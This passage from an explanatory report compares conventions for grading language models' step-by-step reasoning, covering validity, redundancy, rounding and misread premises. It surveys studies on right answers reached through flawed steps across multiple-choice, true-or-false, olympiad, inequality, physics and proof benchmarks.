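A true but useless step, such as "48 is an even number", would count as correct but uninformative for Prasad and colleagues. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, also keep uselessness separate from error. Their method, ReasonEval, uses a language model to estimate three probabilities for each step: that it is positive (correct and helpful), neutral (correct but no help) or negative (incorrect). Two scores follow from these:

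validity = *p*(positive) + *p*(neutral)

redundancy = *p*(neutral)

A solution gets the validity score of its least valid step and the redundancy score of its most redundant step. If the model assigns a probability of 1 to "48 is an even number" being neutral, that step scores 1 for both validity and redundancy. It doesn't lower the solution's validity, but it raises the solution's redundancy to the maximum.

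Yeadon and colleagues also pass useless steps, explicitly allowing irrelevant statements if they are true. This seems sensible, because usefulness is hard to define. After finding 24, for example, a model might check that 24 + 24 = 48. The check makes the solution easier to trust, but it would probably count as redundant under the grading instructions in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), which define a redundant step as one that "adds no new information".

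Researchers still use the two scores. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) reports them for models trained to write shorter solutions by removing useless steps without adding wrong ones. But the paper averages the validity scores rather than counting solutions with no errors.

Some graders also allow a step to be partly valid. The instructions in *PRMBench* (2025) use a scale from −1 (completely incorrect) to +1 (completely correct), with 0 for a partly correct step. The strict rule doesn't allow intermediate values such as 0.8, so whoever applies it has to choose a cut-off, and a different cut-off can change the accuracy score even if the solutions stay the same.

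### Rounding and misreading

Whether rounding is an error depends on the subject. In a proof, replacing the square root of 2 with 1.414 changes the number, and a small difference can decide whether an inequality holds. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* therefore has a rounding judge that fails any solution that calculates with approximate values. Using a decimal to compare the square root of 2 with 1.5 is acceptable, since a person can do that mentally, but doing the same with the square root of 17 is not. The judge for miscalculation allows a small tolerance, such as 0.01. A solution that wrote 1/3 = 0.33 would be within this tolerance, but it would fail the rounding judge if it then used 0.33 in another calculation.

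Measurements in physics have limited precision. Yeadon and colleagues accept a final answer that matches to the precision the problem warrants, but not one that matches only because of excessive rounding. If the correct value is 0.175, an answer of 0.18 is not automatically right. They give no rule for rounding in intermediate steps. A step such as "1/3 = 0.33" is strictly false, but a physicist would probably accept it.

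A misread premise can affect many later steps. In an example that Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators, a body falls from height *R*, but the solution uses 2*R* consistently from step 2 onwards. The first error is step 2, although a separate mistake in step 7 determines the answer. The steps between may all be valid inferences from the false premise, and partial-credit conventions differ on how to score such steps. Under the harsher instructions in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, if a model calculates 15% of 80 as 120 and then states 120 as its answer, both steps are invalid.

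If the solution states the misreading, the strict score is 0 either way, but a model doesn't always state it. If it misreads 48 as 84 and writes only "84 / 2 = 42", the equation is true, and a grader who checks just the arithmetic will pass it. The false claim is only implied, so the grader has to compare the numbers with the problem to find it. Wang and colleagues count misinterpreting the problem as a conceptual error, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues have a label for premises that distort the clues. None of the four inequality judges mainly checks for misreading.

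### The apple solution under each convention

The table applies these rules to the apple solution and to a shorter version that omits the halving step: "24 + 10 = 34. The shop now has 34 apples." None of the papers graded this problem, so the verdicts are interpretations of their rules.

| Convention | With the slip and the remark | Without the halving step |
|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | Fails at step 1 | Passes |
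| Wang and colleagues | Probably passes, as both faults are minor | Probably fails, as a jump in reasoning |
| Guo and colleagues, human grading | Fails, for a calculation error | No clear verdict |
| *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* | Fails, for a miscalculation | Probably passes, as the missing step is simple |
| Lee and Hockenmaier | Fails if validity is required | Fails only if coherence is required |
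| Xia and colleagues | Fails on validity | Passes on validity |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Fails, for a wrong conclusion from a right premise | No clear verdict |

Yeadon et al. and Wang et al. give opposite verdicts on both versions. A model that writes down everything it considers will score higher under the second convention, and one that writes very little will score higher under the first.

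The verdicts for Wang and colleagues are only probable because their annotators are allowed, but not required, to ignore minor errors. One annotator could fail the first version for its miscalculation, while another could pass the shorter version, reasoning that anyone can halve 48.

Under Guo and colleagues' criteria, the shorter version meets the condition that each step must follow from the problem, but it arguably has a logical gap, and none of the five error types is simply a missing step. A human annotator would fail the longer version for its calculation slip, but Guo and colleagues' automatic grader may not. Its instructions leave out calculation errors because other software can check arithmetic.

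Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also leave it unclear how to score the shorter version. The premise that 24 apples remain is correct, but the solution never derives it. An annotator could call the step sound or call the premise an unsupported assumption, and the instruction to mark an error when uncertain favours the second.

The remark about weight would produce more disagreement if it were the solution's only fault. Yeadon and colleagues would fail the solution at step 2. Wang and colleagues would probably ignore the remark, and none of the inequality judges checks for it. Under the survey's criteria, the remark clearly lacks utility, but its groundedness is uncertain because the problem doesn't mention weight and so can't contradict it. ReasonEval defines a valid step as one without mistakes in calculation or logic, and a false claim about apples is not obviously either.

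Guo and colleagues give two definitions of a correct step, which conflict on the remark about the apple's weight. Under the first, a step must follow from the problem and the earlier steps, and the remark doesn't. The second requires only that a step contain none of the listed error types, and the remark fits none of them well. Correcting the weight to 150 grams wouldn't resolve the conflict, since a true statement about an apple's weight doesn't follow from the problem either.

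## An experiment that graded both answers and steps on simple arithmetic and logic

Song and colleagues applied the strict rule to school arithmetic and short puzzles in all three question formats. A wrong step in these problems is usually easy to recognize, so careful graders have less room to disagree about what counts as an error than they do on hard problems. A program scored the final answers of five models, and people read the steps.

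### The problems and the formats

The arithmetic half of the test is a random sample of 300 GSM8K problems. The logic half is 300 bAbI puzzles that each require three facts to solve. The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding two irrelevant facts from other puzzles. For instance, a puzzle about where Mary carried some milk also mentions that Daniel and John went to the office.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, Google's Gemma 7B, and Meta's Llama-8B and Llama-1B, which have 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. Each model answered each question once.

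The basic multiple-choice questions had five options, and the last was always "Something else". In arithmetic problems, one wrong option was 5% away from the right answer, another was 20% away, and a third came from combining numbers in the problem with random operations. A longer version had eleven options.

"Something else" is the right choice when none of the listed values is correct. If a model calculates 23 and 23 isn't in the list, it must have made a mistake unless "Something else" is an option. With that option, 23 could be correct, so the model has to choose between keeping its result and picking a listed value. The researchers tested three arrangements. In the first, every position was correct equally often, so "Something else" was right for 60 of the 300 problems. In the second it was never right, and in the third it was always right.

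The true-or-false prompts proposed either a correct or an incorrect answer, worded as a question ("Is the answer 4?") or as a statement. The models tended to give a verdict before doing any work, so Song and colleagues also tried each wording with an instruction to solve the problem first. This produced eight true-or-false variants, in addition to six multiple-choice variants and one short-answer format. They graded the reasoning by hand for every format except short-answer, about 42,000 written solutions in total.

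### Too high in some formats, too low in others

The table shows some of the largest differences between the two scores. Its multiple-choice rows all have five options, and its true-or-false rows all use the wording without the instruction to solve first.

| Model and problems | Format | Final-answer accuracy | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, GSM8K | "True" is correct | 98.33% | 57.00% |
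| Gemma, bAbI | "True" is correct | 99.33% | 30.67% |
| GPT-4o, bAbI | "Something else" is always correct | 83.67% | 41.81% |
| GPT-3.5, bAbI | "False" is correct | 92.67% | 53.67% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | "Something else" is always correct | 16.67% | 80.00% |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | "Something else" is always correct | 19.00% | 76.67% |
| Gemma, GSM8K | "False" is correct | 10.00% | 45.67% |

In the first four rows, answer matching overstates how well the model reasons. When "True" was the correct answer, Gemma got 295 of the 300 GSM8K verdicts right but reasoned correctly on only 171 problems. At least 124 (295 − 171) and at most 129 (300 − 171) of the correct verdicts therefore came from faulty reasoning, a false-positive share of 42% to 44%.

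In the other three rows, answer matching gives too little credit. Gemma appears in both groups on the same GSM8K problems, and the only difference is whether the proposed answer was right.

These gaps are far too large to be sampling noise, since the standard error of a score near 50% on 300 problems is about 2.9 points.

GPT-3.5's results on GSM8K are good evidence that reasoning accuracy measures something more stable than answer accuracy. Its answer accuracy ranged from 11.33% to 96.67% depending on the format, while its reasoning accuracy stayed between 78.00% and 82.67% in all fourteen hand-graded formats. The format hardly affected the model's arithmetic but greatly affected whether it turned its result into the right letter or verdict. On bAbI, however, GPT-3.5's reasoning accuracy ranged from 20.67% to 93.67%, so the format can affect the steps too.

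### How the answers and steps came apart

Song and colleagues sorted the faulty outputs (those with a wrong answer, a wrong step or both) into ten patterns. On true-or-false questions, models most often got undeserved credit by guessing before doing any reasoning. This pattern accounts for about 96% of Gemma's faulty outputs in the summary chart.

The paper is inconsistent about which questions this chart covers. Its text refers to questions where "False" was correct, while the caption says "True". The scores show that the caption must be right. Gemma gave only 30 correct verdicts on GSM8K when "False" was correct, so right answers with wrong steps could make up at most 10% of its faulty outputs. When "True" was correct, it had 124 to 129 such solutions out of 129 to 134 faulty ones, which is 96%. (The chart's figure for Llama-8B fits too. About 65% of its faulty outputs had wrong steps leading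 to a wrong answer, and its scores on the "False" questions allow at most 60%.)

"Something else" can also reward bad reasoning. When it is the correct option, a model that reaches almost any wrong value will not find that value in the list, and will be marked correct for choosing "Something else". This probably explains much of GPT-4o's score on bAbI, where its reasoning was wrong on 58% of the puzzles but it still selected the right option in at least 72% of those cases.

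Weaker models had the opposite problem. They solved the question correctly, but when their answer wasn't listed, they recalculated until they matched a listed number or just chose the nearest one. This failure to pick "Something else" accounted for about 29% of Gemma's faulty multiple-choice outputs and 14% of Llama-8B's. When the researchers replaced "Something else" with "None of the above", GPT-3.5's score in the always-correct arrangement rose from 16.67% to 32.33%.

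In this experiment, models rarely got the right answer by choosing the option closest to a slightly wrong result. This happened in about 1% of Gemma's faulty multiple-choice outputs. Some models reasoned correctly but chose the wrong option because of ordinary mistakes, such as errors in converting units or decimals. This happened in about 9% of Llama-8B's faulty multiple-choice outputs.

In a related experiment, *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) replaced the right option with "None of the other answers" in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 66% to 9%, and GPT-4o's from 84% to 58%. Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the drop mainly as a sign that models recall answers instead of reasoning. But GPT-3.5 rejected "Something else" on most GSM8K problems even though it had reasoned correctly on 80% of them,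 so some of the drop may come from a tendency to avoid that kind of option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues also suggest that models have learned that such an option is seldom right. Their experiment can't separate the two causes because it scores only the answers.

### What even guessing would add

Suppose a model reasons correctly on a fraction *r* of the problems and always selects the right option when it does. On the remaining 1 − *r*, it guesses evenly among *k* options, so it is right on one in *k* of them. Then

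final-answer accuracy = *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*

The second term is the credit for lucky guesses. If *r* is 60%, the model scores 68% on questions with five options and 80% on true-or-false questions.

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of *r* from the answers alone. With *A* for final-answer accuracy,

*r* = (*A* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*)

This is the usual correction for chance, and Sánchez Salido and colleagues use it to compare questions with different numbers of options. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, awards one point for a right answer and deducts 1/(*k* − 1) for a wrong one. This gives the same result when averaged over questions with the same number of options.

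Song and colleagues graded the steps, so we can test the formula against their data. The table below applies the formula to their reasoning accuracy on the five-option GSM8K questions where "Something else" was never correct.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Answer accuracy from the formula | Actual answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.67% | 94.9% | 91.33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.67% | 84.5% | 83.67% |
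| Gemma | 60.67% | 68.5% | 67.33% |
| Llama-8B | 81.00% | 84.8% | 77.33% |
| Llama-1B | 46.33% | 57.1% | 10.67% |

The formula's estimate is within about a point of the actual score for GPT-3.5 and Gemma, and a few points too high for GPT-4o and Llama-8B. It does not work for Llama-1B, which scored worse than random guessing. A model can score that low only if it often chooses the wrong option, or no option, after sound reasoning. When "Something else" was correct as often as any other option, the estimate was too high for all five models, by 5 to 46 points. For GPT-3.5, for example, it was 84.8%, while the actual score was 69.67%.

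So sound reasoning often doesn't lead to the right selection, which would make the chance correction underestimate how well a model reasons. Even a close match, like Gemma's, could occur because points lost this way happen to offset lucky guesses.

Adding options should reduce the credit for guessing. When the number of options rose from five to eleven, Gemma's answer accuracy should have fallen by about 9 points, after allowing for a small drop in its reasoning accuracy, but it fell by nearly 22. The longer list contains more wrong values close to the right one, so it may mislead the model as well as make guessing harder.

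Models also don't always guess evenly among the options, because the options can contain clues. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested models on legal multiple-choice questions with the question hidden. The scores of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Sonnet differed by 18 percentage points. If both had guessed evenly, they would have scored about the same. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) suggests deducting points for wrong answers and letting models abstain, to discourage guessing. That could reduce false positives from guessing, but a model that confidently reaches the right option through a wrong step would still get full credit.

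### Leaning towards one verdict

Uneven guessing is easy to see on true-or-false questions. Suppose a model solves a fraction *r* of the problems and says "True" on a fraction *t* of the rest. Its score is *r* + (1 − *r*)*t* when "True" is correct and *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *t*) when "False" is correct. The average of the two is *r* + (1 − *r*)/2, whatever the value of *t*. Averaging removes the effect of preferring one word, but the score still includes the (1 − *r*)/2 gained by guessing.

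Song and colleagues report the two conditions separately, but their scores for Gemma are easy to average.

| Gemma, question wording | "True" is correct | "False" is correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, answers | 98.33% | 10.00% | 54.2% |
| GSM8K, reasoning | 57.00% | 45.67% | 51.3% |
| bAbI, answers | 99.33% | 19.00% | 59.2% |
| bAbI, reasoning | 30.67% | 2.67% | 16.7% |

On GSM8K, the gap between answer accuracy and reasoning accuracy is 41 points when "True" is correct but only 3 points when averaged over both conditions, because two large errors cancel. Gemma said "True" almost regardless of the problem, so its answer accuracy was far above its reasoning accuracy when "True" was correct and far below it when "False" was correct. In the "False" condition, it reasoned correctly on 45.67% of the problems but gave the right verdict on only 10%. At most 57% of solutions in the "True"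 condition and 10% in the "False" condition can have both the reasoning and the answer right, so Gemma's joint accuracy over the two conditions can't be higher than 33.5%. If Gemma had answered correctly whenever its reasoning was sound and guessed on the rest, its average answer accuracy would have been about 76%.

The gap remains on bAbI because little of the reasoning was sound. A model that reasons correctly on 16.7% of puzzles and guesses on the rest should average 58.3%, close to Gemma's 59.2%. The match is partly luck, since the formula assumes that *r* is the same in both conditions, but it was 30.67% in one and 2.67% in the other. An average of 59% is weak evidence of reasoning on a balanced true-or-false test, where always answering "True" would score 50%.

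Telling Gemma to solve the problem first removed much of the bias on GSM8K. Its answer accuracy became 77.67% when the correct answer was "True" and 65.00% when it was "False", which suggests that committing to a verdict too early had caused most of the difference.

The instruction did not help Gemma on bAbI when the prompt stated the proposed answer instead of asking about it. When the proposed answer was correct, Gemma gave the right verdict, "True", on every puzzle, and its reasoning accuracy was 90.33%. When the proposed answer to the same puzzles was incorrect, it gave the right verdict, "False", on 1%, and its reasoning accuracy was 1.00%. GPT-3.5's reasoning accuracy in this format was 93.67% with a correct proposal and 26.33% with an incorrect one. It solved 52.67% of the puzzles when the prompt proposed no answer.

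The most likely explanation is that the models worked towards the answer they had been given. If that answer was right, the steps leading to it were often right too. Graders may also have been more lenient when a solution reached the right answer. Either way, checking every step doesn't fully remove the advantage of seeing the answer, so high reasoning accuracy on true-or-false questions may overstate what a model can work out alone.

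The verdict a model prefers depends on the model, the task and the answer words in the prompt. Changing "True or False" to "Yes or No" lowered GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K from 75.67% to 49.00% when the proposed answer was correct, but the change made almost no difference if the prompt also told the model to solve the problem first. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found a similar preference in five models answering English questions about legal texts in one word. Turning a neutral choice between two options into a yes-or-no question raised the number of answers for the second option, now "no", by 31% to 203%. Four of the models also said "no" more often when the question asked whether they disagreed, so they were not simply disagreeing with the claim. One of those four was a larger and newer Gemma model, which favored the opposite verdict from the Gemma model that kept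 saying "True".

Writing out the steps first doesn't always cure the bias. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models to reason step by step about pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres to conclude that an Indian river is not south of an Argentine salt flat. Asked the reverse, it often argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and said no again. By a conservative criterion, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself systematically on 13% of 4,834 pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on only two pairs when it could reason at length before answering. (Different wording might also bring different facts to mind, which would produce some contradictions without any preference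 for a verdict.)

### Weaknesses of the study

The study's largest gap concerns short answers, the usual format for GSM8K. Song and colleagues state that reasoning accuracy for short answers is the same as final-answer accuracy, and the two scores are identical for every model on both sets of problems. This seems to be an assumption rather than a finding, because Uesato and colleagues measured trace errors of 11% to 20% on GSM8K. The study therefore can't show how much ordinary GSM8K scores overstate reasoning. Its test of whether format affects reasoning also compares answer accuracy for short answers with hand-graded steps for the other formats.

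The grading is hard to check. The first author trained three students as graders, and a single student graded all of each model's outputs. This helps when comparing formats for one model, but if one student was more lenient than another, a difference between two models' scores may come from the grading. The first author spot-checked the results, but the paper doesn't report how often two graders agreed. It also gives little detail on what counted as an error, beyond requiring every step to be correct.

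The paper also has some clerical errors. Llama-1B's answer accuracy on bAbI problems where "False" was correct is 19.33% in one table and 45.00% in another. The second figure is probably right, because it matches the difference between the two verdicts that the paper reports elsewhere. Some percentages, including GPT-4o's 41.81%, are impossible with 300 problems but fit 299, so a few outputs seem to be missing. One sample problem asks how to divide three dozen eggs among four children and gives the answer as 23 instead of 9. These errors don't affect the large gaps, but they are a reason not to read much into differences of a point or two.

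The models are also old. Song and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024 and published it in July 2025. GPT-4o already showed much smaller gaps than the others on arithmetic, with answer and reasoning scores on GSM8K never more than about 5 points apart. A repeat with current models would probably find only small gaps on problems this easy.

On harder calculations, newer models still score higher when given options. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, tested models on 670 atmospheric science questions, first as multiple choice with four options and then without options, where the model had to write a program to calculate the answer. After correction for chance, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.7% with options. Without them it scored 61.9%, even when any result within 20% of the key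 counted as right. GPT-5.5 scored 73.5% with options and 53.0% without.

Some of this difference comes from faulty answer keys, which a model can still match by picking the nearest option. With the suspect questions removed, the gap was 12 to 27 points across the models tested. Ran and colleagues often found that a model calculated the same wrong value in both forms, then chose the closest option when it had a list. Correct answers from wrong working, which were rare in the GSM8K experiment, are therefore common where calculations are harder. Ran and colleagues didn't grade the steps, though, so their gap isn't a false-positive share.

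### Asking each question 32 times

A single attempt per problem can't distinguish a model that can solve it from one that got the answer by luck. Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, sampled 32 solutions to each question to compare a model's success rate with chance. They call a question solvable for a model if the model's true success rate on it is above 1/*k*, the rate expected from guessing evenly among *k* answer choices.

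The model's true success rate on a question is unknown, so they estimate the probability that it exceeds 1/*k*, the rate expected from guessing among *k* options. They start by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the 32 results. With five options, guessing would give about six right answers. The probability that the question is solvable is about 3% if the model gets 2 of the 32 right, 50% if it gets 6 right, and 99% if it gets 12 right.

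They then checked the steps with a model judge, GPT-4.1, which agreed with human verdicts on 97% of 200 GSM8K solutions. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options, their estimate of solvability closely followed the share of questions for which the model had written at least one fully correct solution. When a model rarely got a question right, its few right answers usually came with wrong steps, as one would expect if many of those answers were guesses.

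Guessing doesn't seem to explain all of the right answers with incorrect steps. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 41.9% of AQuA questions correctly. By the formula, it reasoned correctly on 27.4% of the questions, so about 65% of its right answers should have had correct steps. The judge found correct steps in only 47.0% of them. The shortfalls were similar on GSM8K with six options, where the judge found 66.0% against a predicted 84%, and on MATH with four options, where it found 45.7% against a predicted 59%.

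The comparison is rough because the figures for steps come from 200 questions and the answer scores from 2,000. Each of those 200 questions had at least six solutions with the right answer, so they were probably easier than average for the model, and the true shortfall may be larger. The model seems to have reached the right option through wrong steps more often than one time in *k*, perhaps by ruling out implausible options or by making small errors that didn't change the answer.

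Schumann and Riezler also used solvability in training. When they rewarded the small Llama model for right answers on AQuA, its answer accuracy on MATH rose from 45.1% to 62.5%, but the share of its right answers with correct steps rose only from 45.7% to 46.3%. They then gave less weight to right answers on questions that the model probably couldn't solve. Answer accuracy stayed almost the same, at 62.6%, and the share with correct steps rose to 50.0%.

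## How far scores fall on harder mathematics

When researchers first checked the reasoning behind right answers, they found few errors. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), who popularized step-by-step prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, read 50 GSM8K solutions in which Google's LaMDA had reached the right answer. Two of the 50 were right only by coincidence, a false-positive share of 4%. LaMDA solved only about one GSM8K problem in seven, so these were probably the easiest problems for it.

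Later that year, Uesato and colleagues measured trace errors of 11.4% and 19.8% in the two GSM8K models compared earlier. Choosing among many attempts with a reward model cut trace error to 3.4%, and their highest answer accuracy was 87.3%. The gap between right answers and right reasoning on school arithmetic looked small and seemed to be closing.

The gap between answer accuracy and strict reasoning accuracy is much wider on harder problems. In studies of competition mathematics, olympiad inequalities and advanced physics, the false-positive share ranges from 16% to more than 90%.

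### Competition problems and repeated attempts

Wang and colleagues had people check six models' solutions to 100 problems from MATH, 90 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and 100 from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set. Three of the models were general-purpose Llamas with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the other three were Qwen models trained for mathematics, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters.

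The researchers wanted to know whether false positives disappear when a model gets many attempts at a problem. In the simplest method, best-of-N, the model writes N solutions, a reward model scores each one, and the system submits the one with the highest score. In weighted voting, the system adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer, picks the answer with the highest total, and submits the best-scoring solution that reaches it. Two other methods build solutions step by step, using a process reward model to choose which partial solutions to continue.

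Accuracy generally rose with N under all four methods, both when a program checked the answers and when people read the steps, but the gap between the two scores remained.

If each attempt has a chance *a* of producing a sound solution and a chance *b* of producing a false positive, then false positives make up *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the solutions with right answers. More attempts produce more of both kinds in the same proportion, so the share falls only if the selection method favors sound solutions. A vote can't do this, because both kinds count equally toward the right answer. A reward model could, but the persistent gap suggests that the ones in this study often didn't.

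False positives do the most damage to pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of N attempts has the right answer. For the model above,

pass@N by answers = 1 − (1 − *a* − *b*)ᴺ

pass@N by sound solutions = 1 − (1 − *a*)ᴺ

If a model can never solve a problem properly (*a* = 0) but answers it correctly by luck 2% of the time, then with 256 attempts the first formula gives 99.4% and the second gives 0. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Luck raises best-of-N scores less, because a lucky attempt counts only if the system submits it.

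The results for the largest Qwen model on AIME fit this account. Pass@N was far above best-of-N when a program matched answers, but the gap was smaller when people checked the solutions. Researchers often treat pass@N as the score a perfect selection method could reach, but matching only the answers overstates that score.

Some false positives contain almost no mathematics. In one AIME problem, the task is to find the ratio of two sums over pairs of subsets of {1, 2, …, *n*}, one for *n* = 2022 and the other for *n* = 2021. The 70-billion-parameter Llama listed steps under headings for deriving and simplifying a formula, carried out neither, and gave the correct answer, 245. The problem appears to come from the 2022 contest, so the model may have reproduced the answer from its training data.

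Another problem asks for the largest possible |*a*| + |*b*| + |*c*| if *ax*² + *bx* + *c* stays between −1 and 1 for every *x* from 0 to 1. A Qwen model assumed that the polynomial equals 1, −1 and 1 at *x* = 0, ½ and 1, which gives 8*x*² − 8*x* + 1 and the correct total of 17. The model checked that this polynomial satisfies the condition, but not that every other polynomial that does gives 17 or less.

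The missing half is short. If the values at 0, ½ and 1 are *u*, *v* and *w*, then *a* = 2*u* − 4*v* + 2*w*, *b* = −3*u* + 4*v* − *w* and *c* = *u*. Each value is at most 1 in size, so |*a*| and |*b*| are at most 8, |*c*| is at most 1, and |*a*| + |*b*| + |*c*| is at most 17. Under answer matching, a solution gets the same mark with or without this argument.

The largest Qwen model had a higher false-positive share on harder problem sets. On AIME, the general-purpose Llamas had higher shares than the mathematical models. Even the smallest Qwen had a lower share than a Llama nearly fifty times its size, mainly because the Llama made more logical errors and skipped more steps.

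### Right olympiad answers with no sound derivation

The reasoning models that followed are much better at finding answers. Guo and colleagues tested two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 146 olympiad-style problems with a definite answer. Graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning, and each verdict went through three rounds of review. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

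| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning | False-positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 | 46% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| OpenMathReasoning | 56 | 52 | 30 | 42% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 | 50% |

Answer accuracy is 80.1% and joint accuracy is 39.7%. (The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions with flaws. In the results, 57.7% is the share of right answers with *sound* reasoning, so the introduction seems to have it backwards.)

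None of the 13 right answers in the IMO row had sound reasoning, but the sample is small. Even if a fifth of the models' right IMO answers were soundly reasoned, a sample of this size would contain none about one time in twenty. The row does show how little a right answer to an olympiad problem can reveal about the reasoning behind it. Contestants can often guess the answer from small cases, and most of the marks are for proving it.

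The result also soon stopped being true of the best models. At the 2025 IMO, where markers grade the whole argument, Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, equivalent to full marks on five of the six problems.

### Inequalities that a lucky substitution can solve

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* reports the largest drops. IMO medalists wrote its 200 test problems, which come in two forms. A relation problem asks which sign belongs between two expressions. A bound problem asks for the best constant, as in this one from the training set: find the largest *C* such that, for all real *a*, *b* and *c*,

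√(*a*² + (1 − *b*)²) + √(*b*² + (1 − *c*)²) + √(*c*² + (1 − *a*)²) ≥ *C*

The expression is symmetric in the three variables, so it is natural to guess that it is smallest when they are equal. Setting all three to ½ gives 3√2/2, which is the right answer. But this substitution shows only that *C* can't be larger than that. Proving that the inequality holds for all other values requires a theorem, and the official solution uses Minkowski's inequality.

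Five language-model judges decided whether each answer and its steps were acceptable. Of the 29 models, Grok 3 mini had the largest drop, from 71.5% on answers alone to 6.0% with the steps included. OpenAI's o1 dropped from 62.5% to 8.0%. Its successor, o3, did better, levelling off at around 31% with longer outputs.

The public leaderboard for the benchmark, IneqMath, has further results, including 37.0% for o3. The table shows a selection, with the limit on output length in thousands of tokens.

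| Model | Output limit | Answer accuracy | Joint accuracy | False-positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 66.5% | 47.0% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 68.0% | 43.5% | 36% |
| o3 | 40 | 72.0% | 37.0% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 66.5% | 23.5% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 | 73.0% | 15.5% | 79% |
| o1 | 10 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| Grok 4 | 40 | 76.0% | 8.0% | 89% |
| Grok 3 mini | 10 | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |

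Answer accuracy is a very poor guide here to how sound a model's reasoning is. Sixteen leaderboard entries have answer scores between 62.5% and 76.0%, but their joint accuracy ranges from 6.0% to 47.0%. Grok 4 has the highest answer score and also the largest drop in the paper, at 68 points.

Most of the failed solutions left something unjustified. On average across the paper's models, 85.0% of solutions failed the judge that checks for logical gaps and 59.7% failed the one that checks for generalizing from examples, but only 6.8% contained a miscalculation. The newest models on the leaderboard date from August 2025 and are now several generations old.

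### Hard physics questions with newer models

Yeadon and colleagues tested three stronger models from 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote one solution to each of 79 physics questions. Of the 237 solutions, 154 (65.0%) had the right answer, and 130 (54.9%) had both the right answer and no errors in the steps. Physicists labelled about three-quarters of the solutions, and language models labelled all of them. The lead author then settled the disagreements.

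The drop of 10 points is small compared with those in the earlier studies, and it shrinks to less than a point if only the two solutions with no valid argument for their answers count as false positives.

One of those two solutions shows how a mistake can go undetected when the question is coarse. The task was to count the values in a certain energy spectrum that lie below 14. The solution included the false claim that the non-zero values come in identical pairs. The two values treated as identical are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still correct.

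All 83 solutions with a wrong answer contained at least one error in their steps. This differs from the multiple-choice tests on school arithmetic, where models often reasoned correctly and then selected the wrong option. Yeadon and colleagues used only questions with an exact answer to match, which makes that kind of mistake less likely.

They also removed questions that needed only recall and corrected the answer key for 14 of the 79 questions they kept. Using the original key could have changed answer accuracy by up to 18 points, which would have been a larger distortion than false positives caused on this set.

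### Complete proofs, graded by specialists

A proof problem may have no final answer to check, or one that is easy to guess. One research problem in a 2026 test is to determine whether a given geometric object is contractible (roughly, whether it can shrink continuously to a point). A random guess has a 50% chance of being right, so nearly all the credit has to depend on the argument.

That problem comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on questions they have solved but not published. The first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that the AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems, while the mathematician Daniel Litt estimated "maybe eight" in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

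*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the stricter second round, held in June. Four systems attempted ten problems without human help, and at least two specialists refereed each of the 39 solutions. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven problems had at least one passing solution. On one of the other three, a metric geometry problem, no system made substantial progress.

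The referees repeatedly noticed solutions that covered the routine parts in detail but treated the hardest step only briefly. Some solutions attributed a key fact to "standard arguments", and some cited papers that did not contain the result. A grader who samples a few steps at random would probably miss the problem, since most of the steps are fine.

The strongest system was ProofCouncil, which academics built to call several commercial models and check their work. *ProofCouncil* (2026) lists six passing solutions, one that needed major revisions, and one problem that went unanswered because of a technical failure. The organizers' later announcement implies that seven solutions passed, and Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, gives "six or seven".

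In the third round, in October, ProofCouncil answered nine of ten new problems correctly and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven. First Proof (2026) reports that each problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, about fifty times the $36 cost of GPT-6 Astra's.

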